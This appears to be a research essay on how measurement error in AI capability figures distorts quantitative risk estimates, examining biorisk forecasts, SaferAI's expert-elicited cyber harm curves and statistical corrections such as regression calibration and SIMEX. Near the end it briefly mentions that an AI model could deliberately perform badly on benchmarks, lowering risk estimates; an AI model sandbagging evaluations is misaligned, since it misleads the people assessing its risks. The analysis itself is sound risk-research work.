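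The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% assuming AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions on how to fix problems in virology experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar estimates.

Many possible systems would count as "matching" the best team. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the test. A participant could have imagined a system that only just equals the best team, an average system among those that equal or beat it, or the strongest system likely to exist by 2028. Each interpretation implies a different value of W, and the published medians don't show which one people used. The institute's summary memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*,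 describes the condition as matching the top team, but the caption of a chart about when AI would reach it refers to outperforming the best of five teams.

The question also asked participants to assume that AI reached this level by early 2026, although most expected it after 2030. Those who accepted this assumption had reason to think that AI was advancing faster than they had believed, and that systems in 2028 would be far beyond the threshold. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may therefore include the danger from those later systems as well as the effect of virology skills at the level of the best team.

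The 0.3% is an overall forecast, so it should already include some chance that AI would cross the threshold, and it is not an estimate of the risk below it. If an expert gave crossing a 10% chance, an overall risk of 0.3% and a risk of 1.5% after crossing would imply a risk of about 0.17% without crossing. The risk would then be nine times as high above the threshold as below it, rather than the five times obtained by dividing 1.5% by 0.3%. This is only a rough guide, because the 0.3% and 1.5% are medians and may come from different people.

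Safeguards mattered about as much as capability in the forecasts. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The figure was 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. So an expert who assumed strong safeguards when answering the virology question could have given a much lower figure than one who assumed none, even if both pictured the same AI system.

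### What later forecasts add

AI had already met the virology condition by the time the institute published its results. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the institute found that o3 had matched a group of top virologists by April 2025. One might therefore expect forecasts of the risk to rise from 0.3% towards 1.5%.

They did not do so in a later survey. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, collected around the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. Different people answered the two surveys, and some may not have known about the virology result. Still, the 1.5% figure seems to have been a forecast for something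 more alarming than passing the test turned out to be.

Sixty-five people forecast the risk again after learning that AI had not significantly helped novices in the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked about a repeat of the trial with newer AI models, and specified several success rates instead of a single threshold. The median risk was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. The relationship is nearly linear, since each additional percentage point of success raises the risk by 0.020 percentage points over the first interval and 0.024 over the second.

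These questions don't leave open how far a result is above a threshold, because they specify 25% rather than "at least 25%". But a hypothetical trial result is still a noisy measure of how much AI helps, since a rate of 25% among about 77 people has a standard error of 5 points. After seeing the first results, the median forecaster expected a success rate of only 7% in a 2026 repeat. Someone with that expectation should treat a result of 25% as partly luck, and predict less harm than if 25% were known to be the true rate.

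The institute has also made forecasts for much broader capability levels. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030 if progress was rapid, and 0.08% if it was slow. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. "Match or surpass" again sets no upper limit on capability. The forecasters also argued that rapid progress gives society less time to adapt, so the difference between the two forecasts can't be attributed to capability alone.

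The same difficulty arises with the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of weekly forecasts by AI models. It includes forecasts of how risks would change if capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected. Since expectations change, "faster than expected" could refer to a different true capability from one month to the next.

### Thresholds for action and thresholds for measuring risk

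A threshold can be a good trigger for action even if it measures capability poorly in a harm model. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) argues that tiers force developers to decide in advance which risks are serious and how they will respond. Tiers also let the public see how much risk developers are accepting. Capability tests are relatively simple to run, and a developer can act on the results without estimating the probability and severity of every possible harm.

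Murray and colleagues object that capability thresholds don't measure risk. Caputo and colleagues point out that the threat also depends on who uses a system and under what conditions. They would base tiers on expected harm where possible, use representative scenarios where numbers are too uncertain, and use capability alone only where neither works. Jackson and colleagues similarly criticize cyber thresholds, many of which rest only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have weak links to evidence.

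Each position seems right for its own purpose. A developer deciding whether to add safeguards mainly needs to know which side of the threshold a system is on, and can choose a cautious cutoff when that is unclear. An analyst estimating how steeply harm rises with capability needs to know how far apart the levels are in true capability, which can't be determined from the levels' names.

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks, which link uncertain quantities by probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. In such a network, a test result could change the probability that a system is above a threshold without making it certain. Developers could make this easier by publishing test scores and their uncertainty alongside each classification. A model could then use different harm estimates for a system just past the threshold and one far beyond it.

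## Expert-elicited harm curves applied to real benchmark scores

A risk model can use several capability levels instead of one threshold, with an expert estimate of harm at each. These estimates form an elicited harm curve, which relates one harm parameter, such as an attack's chance of success, to hypothetical capability. The cyber risk models that Murray and colleagues developed at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, use such curves. The experts answer questions about capability levels that nobody has measured, which can produce Berkson error. The researchers then use benchmark results to place a real AI system on the curve, which adds classical error.

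### From a question to a risk estimate

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain how they build the curves. They choose an attack scenario, break it into parts and estimate each part's value for attackers who don't use AI. They then choose a benchmark for each part and ask experts how AI of different abilities would change the value. A simulation combines the answers into an expected annual loss.

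As in the pilot study, the researchers describe a capability level by naming the hardest benchmark task that a hypothetical language model can solve. The model solves this task and easier ones more than nine times in ten, but usually fails or makes mistakes on harder ones. Experts estimate the harm parameter for attackers who have full access to such a model. The researchers encourage them to consider what else the model could do beyond the skills that the task requires. The experts do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Each task gives one point on the curve, and analysts can interpolate between the points.

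The definition of "solve" is this precise because experts in the pilot asked whether the model could solve a task once or consistently, and in one attempt or several. Murray and colleagues also noticed that some experts were answering with different assumptions.

The pilot was a two-hour online workshop with 15 minutes for each of five Cybench tasks. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts estimated a gang's chance of creating malware, starting from the 25% baseline without AI. They worked in two groups, and differences between the groups largely explain the 40–65% range of estimates at the hardest task. The table shows the average final estimates of the five experts whose complete answers were published, three in group A and two in group B.

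| Fastest human time on the hardest task the model can solve | Group A | Group B | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

At the hardest level, everyone in group A gave 70% or more and everyone in group B gave 38%, so the overall average of 58% matches no one's estimate. Group A thought many gangs have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a model that could solve problems this hard. Group B thought the tasks were isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems at once.

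The curve also dips slightly between the second and third tasks, although the third took the fastest human team three times as long. One expert lowered the estimate from 45% to 40% because the longer task seemed more tedious and needed less creativity. Some of the noise in solve times therefore ends up in the curve.

Murray and colleagues studied nine attack scenarios. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part worked on only one scenario, in which a gang of about ten people attacks a small or medium-sized company with ransomware. The scenario has ten parameters and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates. Each set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

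An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios by playing five invented cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The researchers also ran the AI estimators on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. The AI estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but those of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Together, these differences meant that the human estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the AI ones. If the humans were closer to the truth, the estimates of added risk for the other eight scenarios could be much too low.

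The starting point of each curve also depends partly on judgement. To test how well a reviewer could catch bad baseline values, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario. For example, they raised the chance that attackers manage to run their own code on the victim's machines from 50% to 85%, and rewrote the explanation to match. The reviewer objected to all three false values and suggested 60% for this one. This result is encouraging, but the reviewer knew that some values might be false, which experts in a normal review would have no reason to suspect.

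### A typical model or an average over models

These curves have Berkson error because the question sets the level first, and the models that fit it vary around that level in their attack-relevant capability, X. One such model might write excellent code but know little about how companies detect intruders, while another might be good at both.

As with threshold levels, the scatter averages zero only if each level's number is the average true capability of the models in it. But no list of those models exists, so each expert has to imagine one. The pilot's two groups disagreed mostly about this imagined list. Group A expected a model that solves hard puzzles to be good at real attacks, and group B did not. More precise benchmark scores would not resolve this, because the groups disagreed about what a given score means.

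Experts who imagine the same models and understand the question can still give different answers. Suppose that three-quarters of the models at a given level would give the gang a 30% chance of success and the rest would give it a 70% chance. An expert who pictures a typical model answers 30%, while one who averages over all the models answers 40%.

The same difference appears when capability scatters evenly around the level but harm rises at an increasing rate with capability. In the earlier exponential example, scatter with a standard deviation (SD) of 10 points almost doubled the average damage. A panel with both kinds of expert therefore produces a curve that shows neither typical nor average harm, and its shape depends on the mix of experts.

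The average is the right answer if the analyst knows only a model's level, but the wording of the question seems to favour the typical answer. The AI estimators are told to give the most plausible success rate for a single hypothetical model. They are also told to average over attempts, because attackers' skills and victims' defences vary, but they aren't told that models at the same level vary too.

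The way the researchers process the answers can restore some of the averaging. They treat each best guess as the most likely value and fit a distribution to it and the plausible range. For a quantity such as damage, the mean of the fitted distribution is

(a + 4m + b) / 6,

where m is the best guess and a and b are the ends of the distribution. With invented values of $4 million for the best guess and $1 million and $13 million for the ends, the mean is $5 million. If the ends were $3 million and $5 million, the mean would be $4 million, even though the best guess had not changed.

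This effect distorted some of the published results. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk was lower with the AI of the time than without any AI. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The AI estimators expected AI tools to hinder highly skilled attackers, which is possible. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates had, which lowered the mean whether or not AI hindered attackers.

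The fitted mean accounts for differences between models only if the expert's range includes them. The researchers ask for the range to reflect the expert's uncertainty about a parameter, not the parameter's natural variation. An expert who follows this instruction strictly might leave out the variation between models at the same level. If the harm curve bends upwards, the resulting estimate will be too low.

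### Turning benchmark results into a level

To use a curve for a real AI system, the researchers have to decide which hypothetical level the system has reached. They used two benchmarks to do this for the best systems at the time of the study.

BountyBench contains real security flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers used the hardest version of its tasks, in which the AI has to find the flaw. The benchmark has no reliable difficulty rating, so a language model ranked 47 tasks in four ways and the researchers combined the rankings. The best result they knew of came from OpenAI's Codex software running the o3 model on a high setting. It solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41.

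The researchers added the ranks, which gave 113. They then set Codex's level to the largest n for which 1 + 2 + … + n is at most 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and the numbers from 1 to 15 add up to 120, so Codex was at level 14.

This rule gives the right level for a system that solves the n easiest tasks and nothing else, but Codex solved only two of the 14 easiest tasks, along with three that ranked far above level 14. The experts had to assume that a system at a given level could also solve all the easier tasks. Their estimates therefore describe a system with different strengths and weaknesses, which could be more or less useful to an attacker than Codex.

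The level also depends heavily on a few hard tasks. If Codex had failed the task ranked 41, its total would have been 72 and its level would have dropped from 14 to 11. Failing the task ranked 3 would not have changed its level. A lucky success on a hard task can therefore move a system up several levels.

Lucky successes were fairly likely because Codex had three attempts at each task. A system that solves a task one time in five has a 49% chance of solving it at least once in three independent attempts. The task would then count as solved, although the experts' question requires success more than nine times in ten. Murray and colleagues say that using three attempts slightly overestimates capability. The overestimate could be larger, since the rule gives most weight to the hardest tasks, which a system is least likely to solve reliably.

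The researchers then set the level to a task that the estimators had judged. The AI estimators had judged the task at rank 14, so the level needed no adjustment. The human experts had judged only five tasks, and the researchers rounded down to one from a program called LibreChat. They give its rank as 13 in their explanation but as 16 in their list of chosen tasks. If 16 is correct, they rounded up. Rounding down would have led to the task ranked 3, and the human estimates for the best AI of the time would have come from a much lower point on the curve.

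The public BountyBench leaderboard did not include newer models, which probably made the level too low. Rounding down also lowers the level, while allowing three attempts raises it. Nothing ensures that these errors cancel out, so they don't satisfy the classical assumption that the average error is zero. Luck in solving individual tasks is closer to a classical error.

For Cybench, the researchers had an overall score but no list of solved tasks for the leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tried three ways to convert the score.

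- The model had solved 55% of the 37 tasks that its developer could run, or about 20. The researchers assumed that it would fail the other five in the full set of 42, and placed it at the 20th-easiest task, which took the fastest human team 45 minutes.
- They counted only the easy tasks, which take humans less than 21 minutes and which the model solved 99% of the time. The hardest of these that the experts had judged takes 11 minutes.
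- They added the first half of the medium tasks, because the model solved about half of that group. This led back to the 45-minute task.

Murray and colleagues describe the results as almost perfectly consistent, but rounding created much of that agreement. For the human estimates, all three methods led to the 11-minute task because the next task that the experts had judged was too hard. The 11-minute task is the 11th-easiest in the full set, and the next judged task is the 24th-easiest. Rounding down from rank 20 to rank 11 therefore discarded about two-thirds of the distance between the two tasks, which interpolation would have kept.

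For the AI estimates, two methods gave a 43-minute task and the other gave the 11-minute task. The researchers used the 43-minute task, which belongs to a group that the model solved only half the time. The experts' question requires reliable success, so the method that counts only easy tasks fits it better. The Cybench level may therefore have been too high for that question in the eight scenarios without human estimates.

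### Reading a noisy score into the curve

The earlier equations for a figure with both classical and Berkson error describe this situation well. Let L be the level whose description the AI system actually fits. Its attack-relevant capability is X = L + V, where V is the difference between this system and the average system at its level. The benchmark gives the level as W = L + U, where U is the error from luck, the choice of tasks and the conversion of the score to a level. If the experts averaged properly, their curve h gives the expected harm at each true level L, but the analyst knows only W.

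Looking up h(W) treats the measured level as the true one. The expected harm given the score is instead

the sum over all levels l of P(L = l given W) × h(l),

which weights the harm at each level by the probability that the system is really there.

Take an invented case in which the chance of a successful attack is 0.32, 0.35 and 0.50 at three neighbouring levels. The benchmark puts a system at the middle level, but the analyst thinks there is a 25% chance that it is really one level lower and a 25% chance that it is one level higher. The expected chance of success is

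0.25 × 0.32 + 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.38.

Reading the curve at the middle level gives 0.35, which is too low because moving up a level adds much more harm than moving down removes. If the three values were 0.32, 0.47 and 0.50, the curve would bend the other way, and the middle value of 0.47 would be too high because the average would be 0.44.

The weights of 25%, 50% and 25% assume that the three levels were equally plausible before the test, which is unlikely for a system with an unusually high score. Suppose that, among comparable systems, five are at the lower level for every two at the middle level and one at the upper level. If the test is still twice as likely to give the correct level as to be one level off in a given direction, the weights become 50%, 40% and 10%. The expected chance of success is then 0.35, the same as at the middle level, because the adjustment for an unusually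 high score cancels the effect of the curve's shape. If high levels were rarer still, the expected chance would fall below 0.35.

This adjustment matters especially for estimates of the best AI systems, because the researchers looked for the best result on each benchmark, and the highest score often reflects luck as well as capability. How much to adjust depends on which systems count as comparable. Comparing a new model with much older ones would lower its estimated capability too far, because models have improved so quickly.

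The software behind the risk models can handle this kind of uncertainty, because each benchmark has a node in a Bayesian network where analysts can spread probability across several levels. Murray and colleagues mention this option for cases where an AI model's capability is uncertain or attackers use several models. For their published results, however, they gave one level a probability of 100%.

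Spreading the probability corrects for uncertainty about L, but not for V, the differences between models at the same level. If the experts pictured a typical model at each level, the estimate still omits those differences. If the experts averaged over them, an analyst who widens the weights to allow for the same differences counts them twice. In the exponential example, a scatter with an SD of 5 points raises average damage by 18%, and counting it twice would raise the estimate by 39%.

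Murray and colleagues also estimated the risk from a hypothetical AI system that could solve the hardest judged task on each benchmark. That estimate has no classical error in the capability level, because they assumed the level instead of measuring it. The estimate for the best AI of the time includes both the Berkson scatter and the errors in the score. A comparison of the two estimates therefore reflects both a real difference in capability and the fact that one level was assumed and the other measured.

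The same error in the level can also matter more on BountyBench than on Cybench, because experts' risk estimates rose more steeply across the BountyBench tasks. A mistake in converting five solved tasks to level 14 could therefore affect the final loss a good deal.

### One hidden capability, many attack steps

An attacker who uses the same AI model throughout an attack has the same advantage or disadvantage at every step. If the model is more capable than expected for its level, every step becomes easier. Multiplying each step's average chance of success doesn't account for this.

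Suppose that an attack has five steps and that models at a stated level are equally likely to be weak or strong. Each step succeeds with probability 0.2 with a weak model and 0.6 with a strong one. The average chance that the whole attack succeeds is

(0.2⁵ + 0.6⁵) / 2 = 0.039.

An expert who considers one step at a time would correctly put its average chance of success at 0.4. But multiplying that estimate across five steps gives 0.4⁵ = 0.010, and the true chance is almost four times as high. Nearly all the successful attacks use the strong model, and the average for a single step doesn't show how much better that model is over a whole attack.

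Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for the chance of success at each step given success at the previous step. In the example, the correct answers are as follows.

| Step | Chance of success, given success at every earlier step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.60 |

The chances rise because each success makes it more likely that the attacker has the strong model. Their product is 0.039, so this method removes the error completely if the experts answer correctly.

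Mentioning only the previous step is enough in principle, since an attack can't reach the fourth step without getting through the first three. But an expert might think only about the step named in the question and forget what the earlier successes imply. In the example, this expert would answer 0.4 for the first step and 0.5 for each of the others, giving a product of 0.025. Wording the question this way would then remove about half of the error.

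The experts may not have made even this adjustment. They would have had to infer that a model that had helped with several difficult steps was probably stronger than most models at its level. The question describes one hypothetical model, so they may not have thought that earlier successes revealed anything about its strength. In the workshop discussion, some experts put the chance of success at the ransomware attack's impact step close to 100% for the strongest AI, because attackers who had got that far would know the victim's systems well. This is a good reason to raise the estimate, but it concerns the attackers' knowledge and not the hidden strength of their AI.

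The researchers also argue that the benchmark level captures some of the dependence between steps. This is true of differences between levels, because a higher level raises the chance of success at several steps together, but not of differences between models at the same level, such as the weak and strong models in the example.

The simulation preserves another part of the dependence by taking all the values in each run from a single expert. If one expert gives every step a 0.2 chance of success and another gives every step 0.6, the simulation correctly produces an average chance of 0.039 that all five steps succeed. But suppose both experts are unsure whether the model is weak or strong, and both give a best guess of 0.4 for each step, with a wide range. The simulation then draws each step's value separately from that range, as if the model could be strong at one step and weak at the next.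 Unless the experts have raised their later estimates to allow for earlier successes, the average falls to 0.010.

Errors in the benchmark score also affect every step. Suppose each of five steps has the same chances of success as before, 0.32, 0.35 and 0.50 at the three levels, and the steps are independent given the true level.

| Probability of the lower, middle and upper level | One step | Whole attack |
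|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.35 | 0.0053 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 0.38 | 0.0113 |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.35 | 0.0069 |

Allowing for an uncertain score raises the chance of success by only 9% at one step but more than doubles it for the whole attack. The weights that made no difference to a single step raise the estimate for the whole attack by 31%. An analyst therefore can't check each step separately and conclude that the uncertainty doesn't matter. Spreading probability across levels at the benchmark's node gives the right result here, because each run of the simulation uses the same level for every step that depends on that benchmark. The scenarios use two benchmarks, though, so the analyst would also have to make the errors in the Cybench and BountyBench scores positively correlated.

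Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, but their risk models don't include this link. Suppose that a weak AI model leads to 100 attacks a year with a 2% chance of success, and a strong one to 400 attacks with an 8% chance. If the two are equally likely, the expected number of successful attacks is 17 a year, but multiplying the average number of attacks by the average chance of success gives only 12.5. Asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the earlier steps did can't correct this underestimate, because the number of attacks isn't a step that succeeds or fails.

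A more complete solution is to add the hidden capability to the network as a node that influences every part of the scenario. Murray and colleagues describe such shared nodes, with the attackers' skill as an example, but left them out of the cyber models for simplicity. Adding this node would require estimating how much AI models at the same level differ and how strongly those differences affect each part.

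Murray and colleagues do consider one shared cause of error that could affect all the scenarios. Benchmark scores can be too low because evaluators fail to get the best performance out of a model, or because the model deliberately performs badly. Either would lower the estimated risk in every scenario that uses the score. Adding more scenarios would not average the error out. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty would outweigh any other in their risk models if they included it.

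### Should experts estimate the outcome directly?

Many of these problems arise because the researchers ask experts about small parts of an attack and combine the answers themselves. They could instead show the experts an AI system and ask how much damage it would cause in a year.

Experts who can examine a system know much more about it than they could learn from two benchmark scores. They can also allow for reactions that the step-by-step models leave out. If attacks become very profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and victims will spend more on defence. Such reactions could change the total by more than any error in a single step. Experts might also accept every probability in the model and still think the total is badly wrong, because the organisers decide how to combine the steps.

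SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. Experts given a broad question may imagine different attacks, which makes it hard to tell whether they disagree about the risk or about what the question means. Some older research on expert judgement also found that breaking a question into parts improves the answers. The researchers accept that this may not hold for AI risk, and that the improvement might be lost when they combine the parts. They would like to collect direct estimates as well, and use them to check those built from parts.

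Murray and colleagues also point out that separate steps show where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide what to protect. But they recognise that experts who estimate separate steps may each have a different method of attack in mind, so the combined result may not describe any attack that could really happen. Murray and colleagues therefore avoid dividing a step when experts know more about its overall outcome than about the ways of achieving it.

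The objection combines the choice of whether to ask experts about steps or total harm with the choice of whether to ask about a hypothetical level or a real system. Experts could estimate the total annual damage from a hypothetical model that solves every task up to a given one. This would avoid the errors from multiplying averages, but models would still vary around the level, and analysts would still have to convert real scores into levels. Asking about the total damage from a real system also avoids the conversion, although experts may misjudge what the system can do.

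Direct estimates for a real system seem better when a developer must decide whether to release it and experts can study it first. They are less useful for planning ahead because they don't give a curve that applies to later systems. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks partly to help with planning, since experts can judge a benchmark level that no AI has reached.

It is also uncertain how well people can estimate the total. In the five-step example, about one attack in 26 succeeds, while multiplying the averages gives one in 98. An expert who thinks about the whole attack at once could in principle arrive at the first figure, but few people have reliable intuitions about probabilities this small. If the same experts gave both kinds of estimate and the direct one was much higher, the reason could be a hidden capability shared across the steps, or that the experts had allowed for a growing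 number of attackers.

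## Telling the two errors apart and correcting for them

An analyst can usually tell which type of error to expect from how a capability figure was produced. The analyst can then use data to estimate the size of the error and, if a more accurate measure of capability is available for some systems, to check whether they identified the type correctly.

### What repeated tests can show

Testing the same system twice gives a direct estimate of the variance of classical error, var(U). The system's true capability is the same both times, so any difference between the scores comes from error. If the two errors are independent, the difference has variance 2 var(U), so half the average squared difference estimates var(U).

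In the earlier invented example, the average squared difference would be 50, so var(U) would be 25. The scores have a variance of 125, so the variance of true capability is 100 and the reliability ratio λ is 100/125, or 0.8. Keogh and White describe a shortcut for finding λ under classical error, which is to regress the second score on the first and take the slope.

The second test has to repeat everything that could have turned out differently, including the choice of tasks. If an evaluator reruns the same 40 tasks, any luck in that choice affects both scores equally. If this luck accounts for half of the error variance of 25, reruns would put the error variance at 12.5 and λ at 0.9, and the corrected harm slope would be 0.044 instead of 0.05. Using new tasks of the same kind avoids this error. In models like SaferAI's, which convert scores to levels, the analyst should also redo the conversion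 for each run, since one extra solved task can change the level considerably.

Repeated measurements can also show whether the error grows with capability. Keogh and White suggest plotting the standard deviation (SD) of each subject's scores against their average. If the SD rises with the average, the error may be multiplicative, and taking logarithms of the scores may make the SD constant.

Repeated measurements can't measure Berkson error, because an assigned level is the same every time. The paper *inlamemi* (2024), which describes software for correcting measurement error, explains that the analyst can observe only var(W) in the equation var(X) = var(W) + var(V). Asking experts the same question about a hypothetical system twice would show how consistent the experts are, but not how much the systems that fit the description differ.

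### What a better measure of capability adds

In medicine, a validation study records both the true exposure and the error-prone measurement for some subjects. *Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) notes that researchers can then examine the form of the error directly. Nobody can observe an AI system's true capability, so the nearest equivalent is an expensive test closer to the harm, such as an exercise in which people use the system to attack a realistic company network. Boe and colleagues explain that such a reference measure can replace the true value if it is right on average and its error is random.

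The analyst can regress the reference measure on the recorded level. With a perfect reference, the earlier invented examples would give these slopes.

| | Classical error only | Berkson error only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True capability regressed on recorded level | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Recorded level regressed on true capability | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Random error in the reference doesn't bias the slopes in the top row, where the reference is the outcome, but it flattens those in the bottom row. The analyst therefore needs repeated reference tests to distinguish classical error from a mixture. Repeats also help measure Berkson scatter. If reference results vary around the assigned level with a variance of 34, and repeats show that the reference's own error accounts for 9, then var(V) is 34 − 9 = 25.

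In the classical example, this requires about 16 systems for the gap between 0.8 and 1 to equal two standard errors if the reference is perfect, and about 36 if the reference's error is as large as the benchmark's. The two measures must also use the same scale. If they don't, the analyst can still predict the reference result from the recorded level, and then report harm per unit of the reference.

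### Why harm data alone are not enough

Suppose an analyst has only benchmark scores and harm figures, and the fitted slope is 0.04. The true slope could be 0.04 with Berkson error, or 0.05 with classical error and a reliability of 0.8. If capability and all the errors are normally distributed, both explanations can produce the same distribution of data. A larger dataset would make the estimate of the fitted slope more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

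The amount of Berkson error can be just as hard to determine. *Identifiability of logistic regression with homoscedastic error* (2015) cites a proof that data can't determine the slope of the S-curve Φ(α + βX) if the variance of the Berkson error is unknown. For example, a fitted slope of 1.41 is consistent with a true slope of 1.41 and no Berkson error, a true slope of 2 and an error variance of 0.25, or a true slope of 3.16 and an error variance of 0.4.

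Extra outcomes can help. *Regressions with Berkson errors in covariates* (2013) gives conditions under which a Berkson model becomes identifiable with an instrument, which can be a second outcome that also depends on the true value. To see why, suppose that two harms have slopes β₁ and β₂. After the analyst fits each harm to the assigned level, the remaining variation in both contains the same scatter V, so the residuals have a covariance of

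β₁β₂ var(V).

If the slopes are 0.05 and 2 and the covariance is 2.5, var(V) is 25. This works only if nothing else affects both harms. The number of people who use an AI system probably affects most kinds of harm, so the method could easily overestimate the scatter. The method also requires Berkson error, since classical error makes the residuals covary too.

### Regression calibration step by step

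Regression calibration corrects for classical error by replacing each score with the true capability one would expect from it.

1. Estimate the average score μ, the error variance and λ, using repeated tests or a reference measure.
2. For each system, calculate the expected true capability, E(X | W) = μ + λ(W − μ).
3. Fit the harm model to these expected values instead of the scores.
4. Adjust the standard errors, because λ is itself an estimate.

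If μ is 50 and λ is 0.8, a system that scores 70 gets a value of 66, and one that scores 30 gets 34. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 32, but the difference in harm stays the same, so the slope rises from 0.04 to 0.05. In a straight-line model with no other variables, dividing the original slope by λ gives the same answer.

Replacing one imperfect figure with another removes the bias because, as Boe and colleagues explain, the new value has Berkson error, which doesn't bias a straight-line slope. The posterior-mean scores discussed earlier also have this kind of error.

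Step 4 matters most when there are few systems. Standard software treats the calibrated values as if λ were known exactly. In a study of potassium intake and high blood pressure, Boe and colleagues found that this made the standard error 11% too small. They recommend using the bootstrap to repeat the entire analysis, including the estimate of λ, on at least 1,000 random resamples of the data. The understatement could be much larger in an AI study. If the true λ is 0.8 and an analyst estimates it by regressing second scores on first scores for 20 systems, the estimate's standard error is about 0.14. The estimate could easily be 0.7 or 0.9, which would change a fitted slope of 0.04 to a corrected slope of 0.057 or 0.044.

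The estimate of λ must also be appropriate for the systems in the harm model. *Improving Transportability of Regression Calibration Under the Main/External Validation Study Design* (2025) covers corrections that use data from a different study. With classical error, it may be reasonable to assume that scores vary around true values in the same way in both studies, even if the true values have different distributions. An analyst with test data from older AI systems could therefore use the same error variance of 25 and recalculate λ for the new systems.

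### Other variables and curved harm

If the harm model includes other variables, the calibration must include them too. Suppose release date explains three-quarters of the variance in true capability. Among systems released at the same time, capability then has a variance of 25, the same as the test error, so the relevant λ is 0.5. A harm model that includes release date will give a capability slope of 0.025. Dividing this by 0.5 gives the correct slope of 0.05, while dividing by the overall λ of 0.8 gives only 0.031.

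In *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, Nab and Groenwold (2021) show the same effect in simulations of blood pressure and kidney function. They made blood pressure depend more strongly on age, which increased the overall reliability of the readings from 0.625 to 0.98. But the age-adjusted slope was still 0.625 of its true value.

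In an example with real data, Boe and colleagues used calibration to estimate potassium intake, partly from whether people took supplements. When their model for high blood pressure also included supplement use, 20% higher potassium intake was associated with an odds ratio of 0.76 for high blood pressure. When they left supplement use out of that model but kept it in the calibration, the odds ratio was 0.90 and no longer statistically significant.

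This rule creates a dilemma if a useful predictor of capability is also a result of it. More capable systems may attract more users, and more users may cause more harm. An analyst who uses the number of users to predict capability must also include it in the harm model, but the capability slope then excludes any harm that capability causes by attracting users.

Regression calibration is only approximate for most curved harm functions. Boe and colleagues say that the remaining bias in logistic models is small if the outcome is rare, the error is small or the association is modest. If harm depends on a transformation of capability, the analyst should estimate the transformed value directly. For harm that starts at a threshold, this means calculating the probability that a system's capability exceeds the threshold, because checking only whether its expected capability does would treat a system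 with a 40% chance of being dangerous as harmless.

### Simulation-extrapolation

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) needs the original data and an estimate of the error variance. The analyst adds more error to the scores, typically with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original error variance, and refits the harm model each time. Repeating this about 100 times for each amount and averaging the slopes removes most of the simulation noise. The analyst then fits a curve to the averages and extends it back to the point of zero error.

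In the running example, the slopes would be as follows.

| Added error, as a multiple of the original variance | Harm slope |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0400 |
| 0.5 | 0.0364 |
| 1 | 0.0333 |
| 1.5 | 0.0308 |
| 2 | 0.0286 |

Removing the original error corresponds to a multiple of −1. A straight line through the five slopes gives 0.045 at that point, and a quadratic curve gives 0.049. A curve of the form a + b/(c + multiple), which Wu and colleagues list among the standard choices, gives exactly 0.05. The choice of curve matters more when the scores are less reliable. At a reliability of 0.5, the quadratic curve would give 0.037, about 25% too low.

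This probably explains much of the bias that Nab and Groenwold found when they compared SIMEX with regression calibration in linear and logistic models. In their simulations, the median bias was 0.8% for regression calibration and −19% for SIMEX. In data on pregnant women, the uncorrected slope relating blood pressure to a measure of kidney function was 1.18. Regression calibration raised it to 2.04, and SIMEX to only 1.67.

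They recommend regression calibration, but SIMEX did better in the blinded comparison by Sedki and colleagues, which mostly tested curved relationships. Regression calibration is the better default for a straight-line harm model, while SIMEX is worth trying for a curved one, with more than one extrapolation curve.

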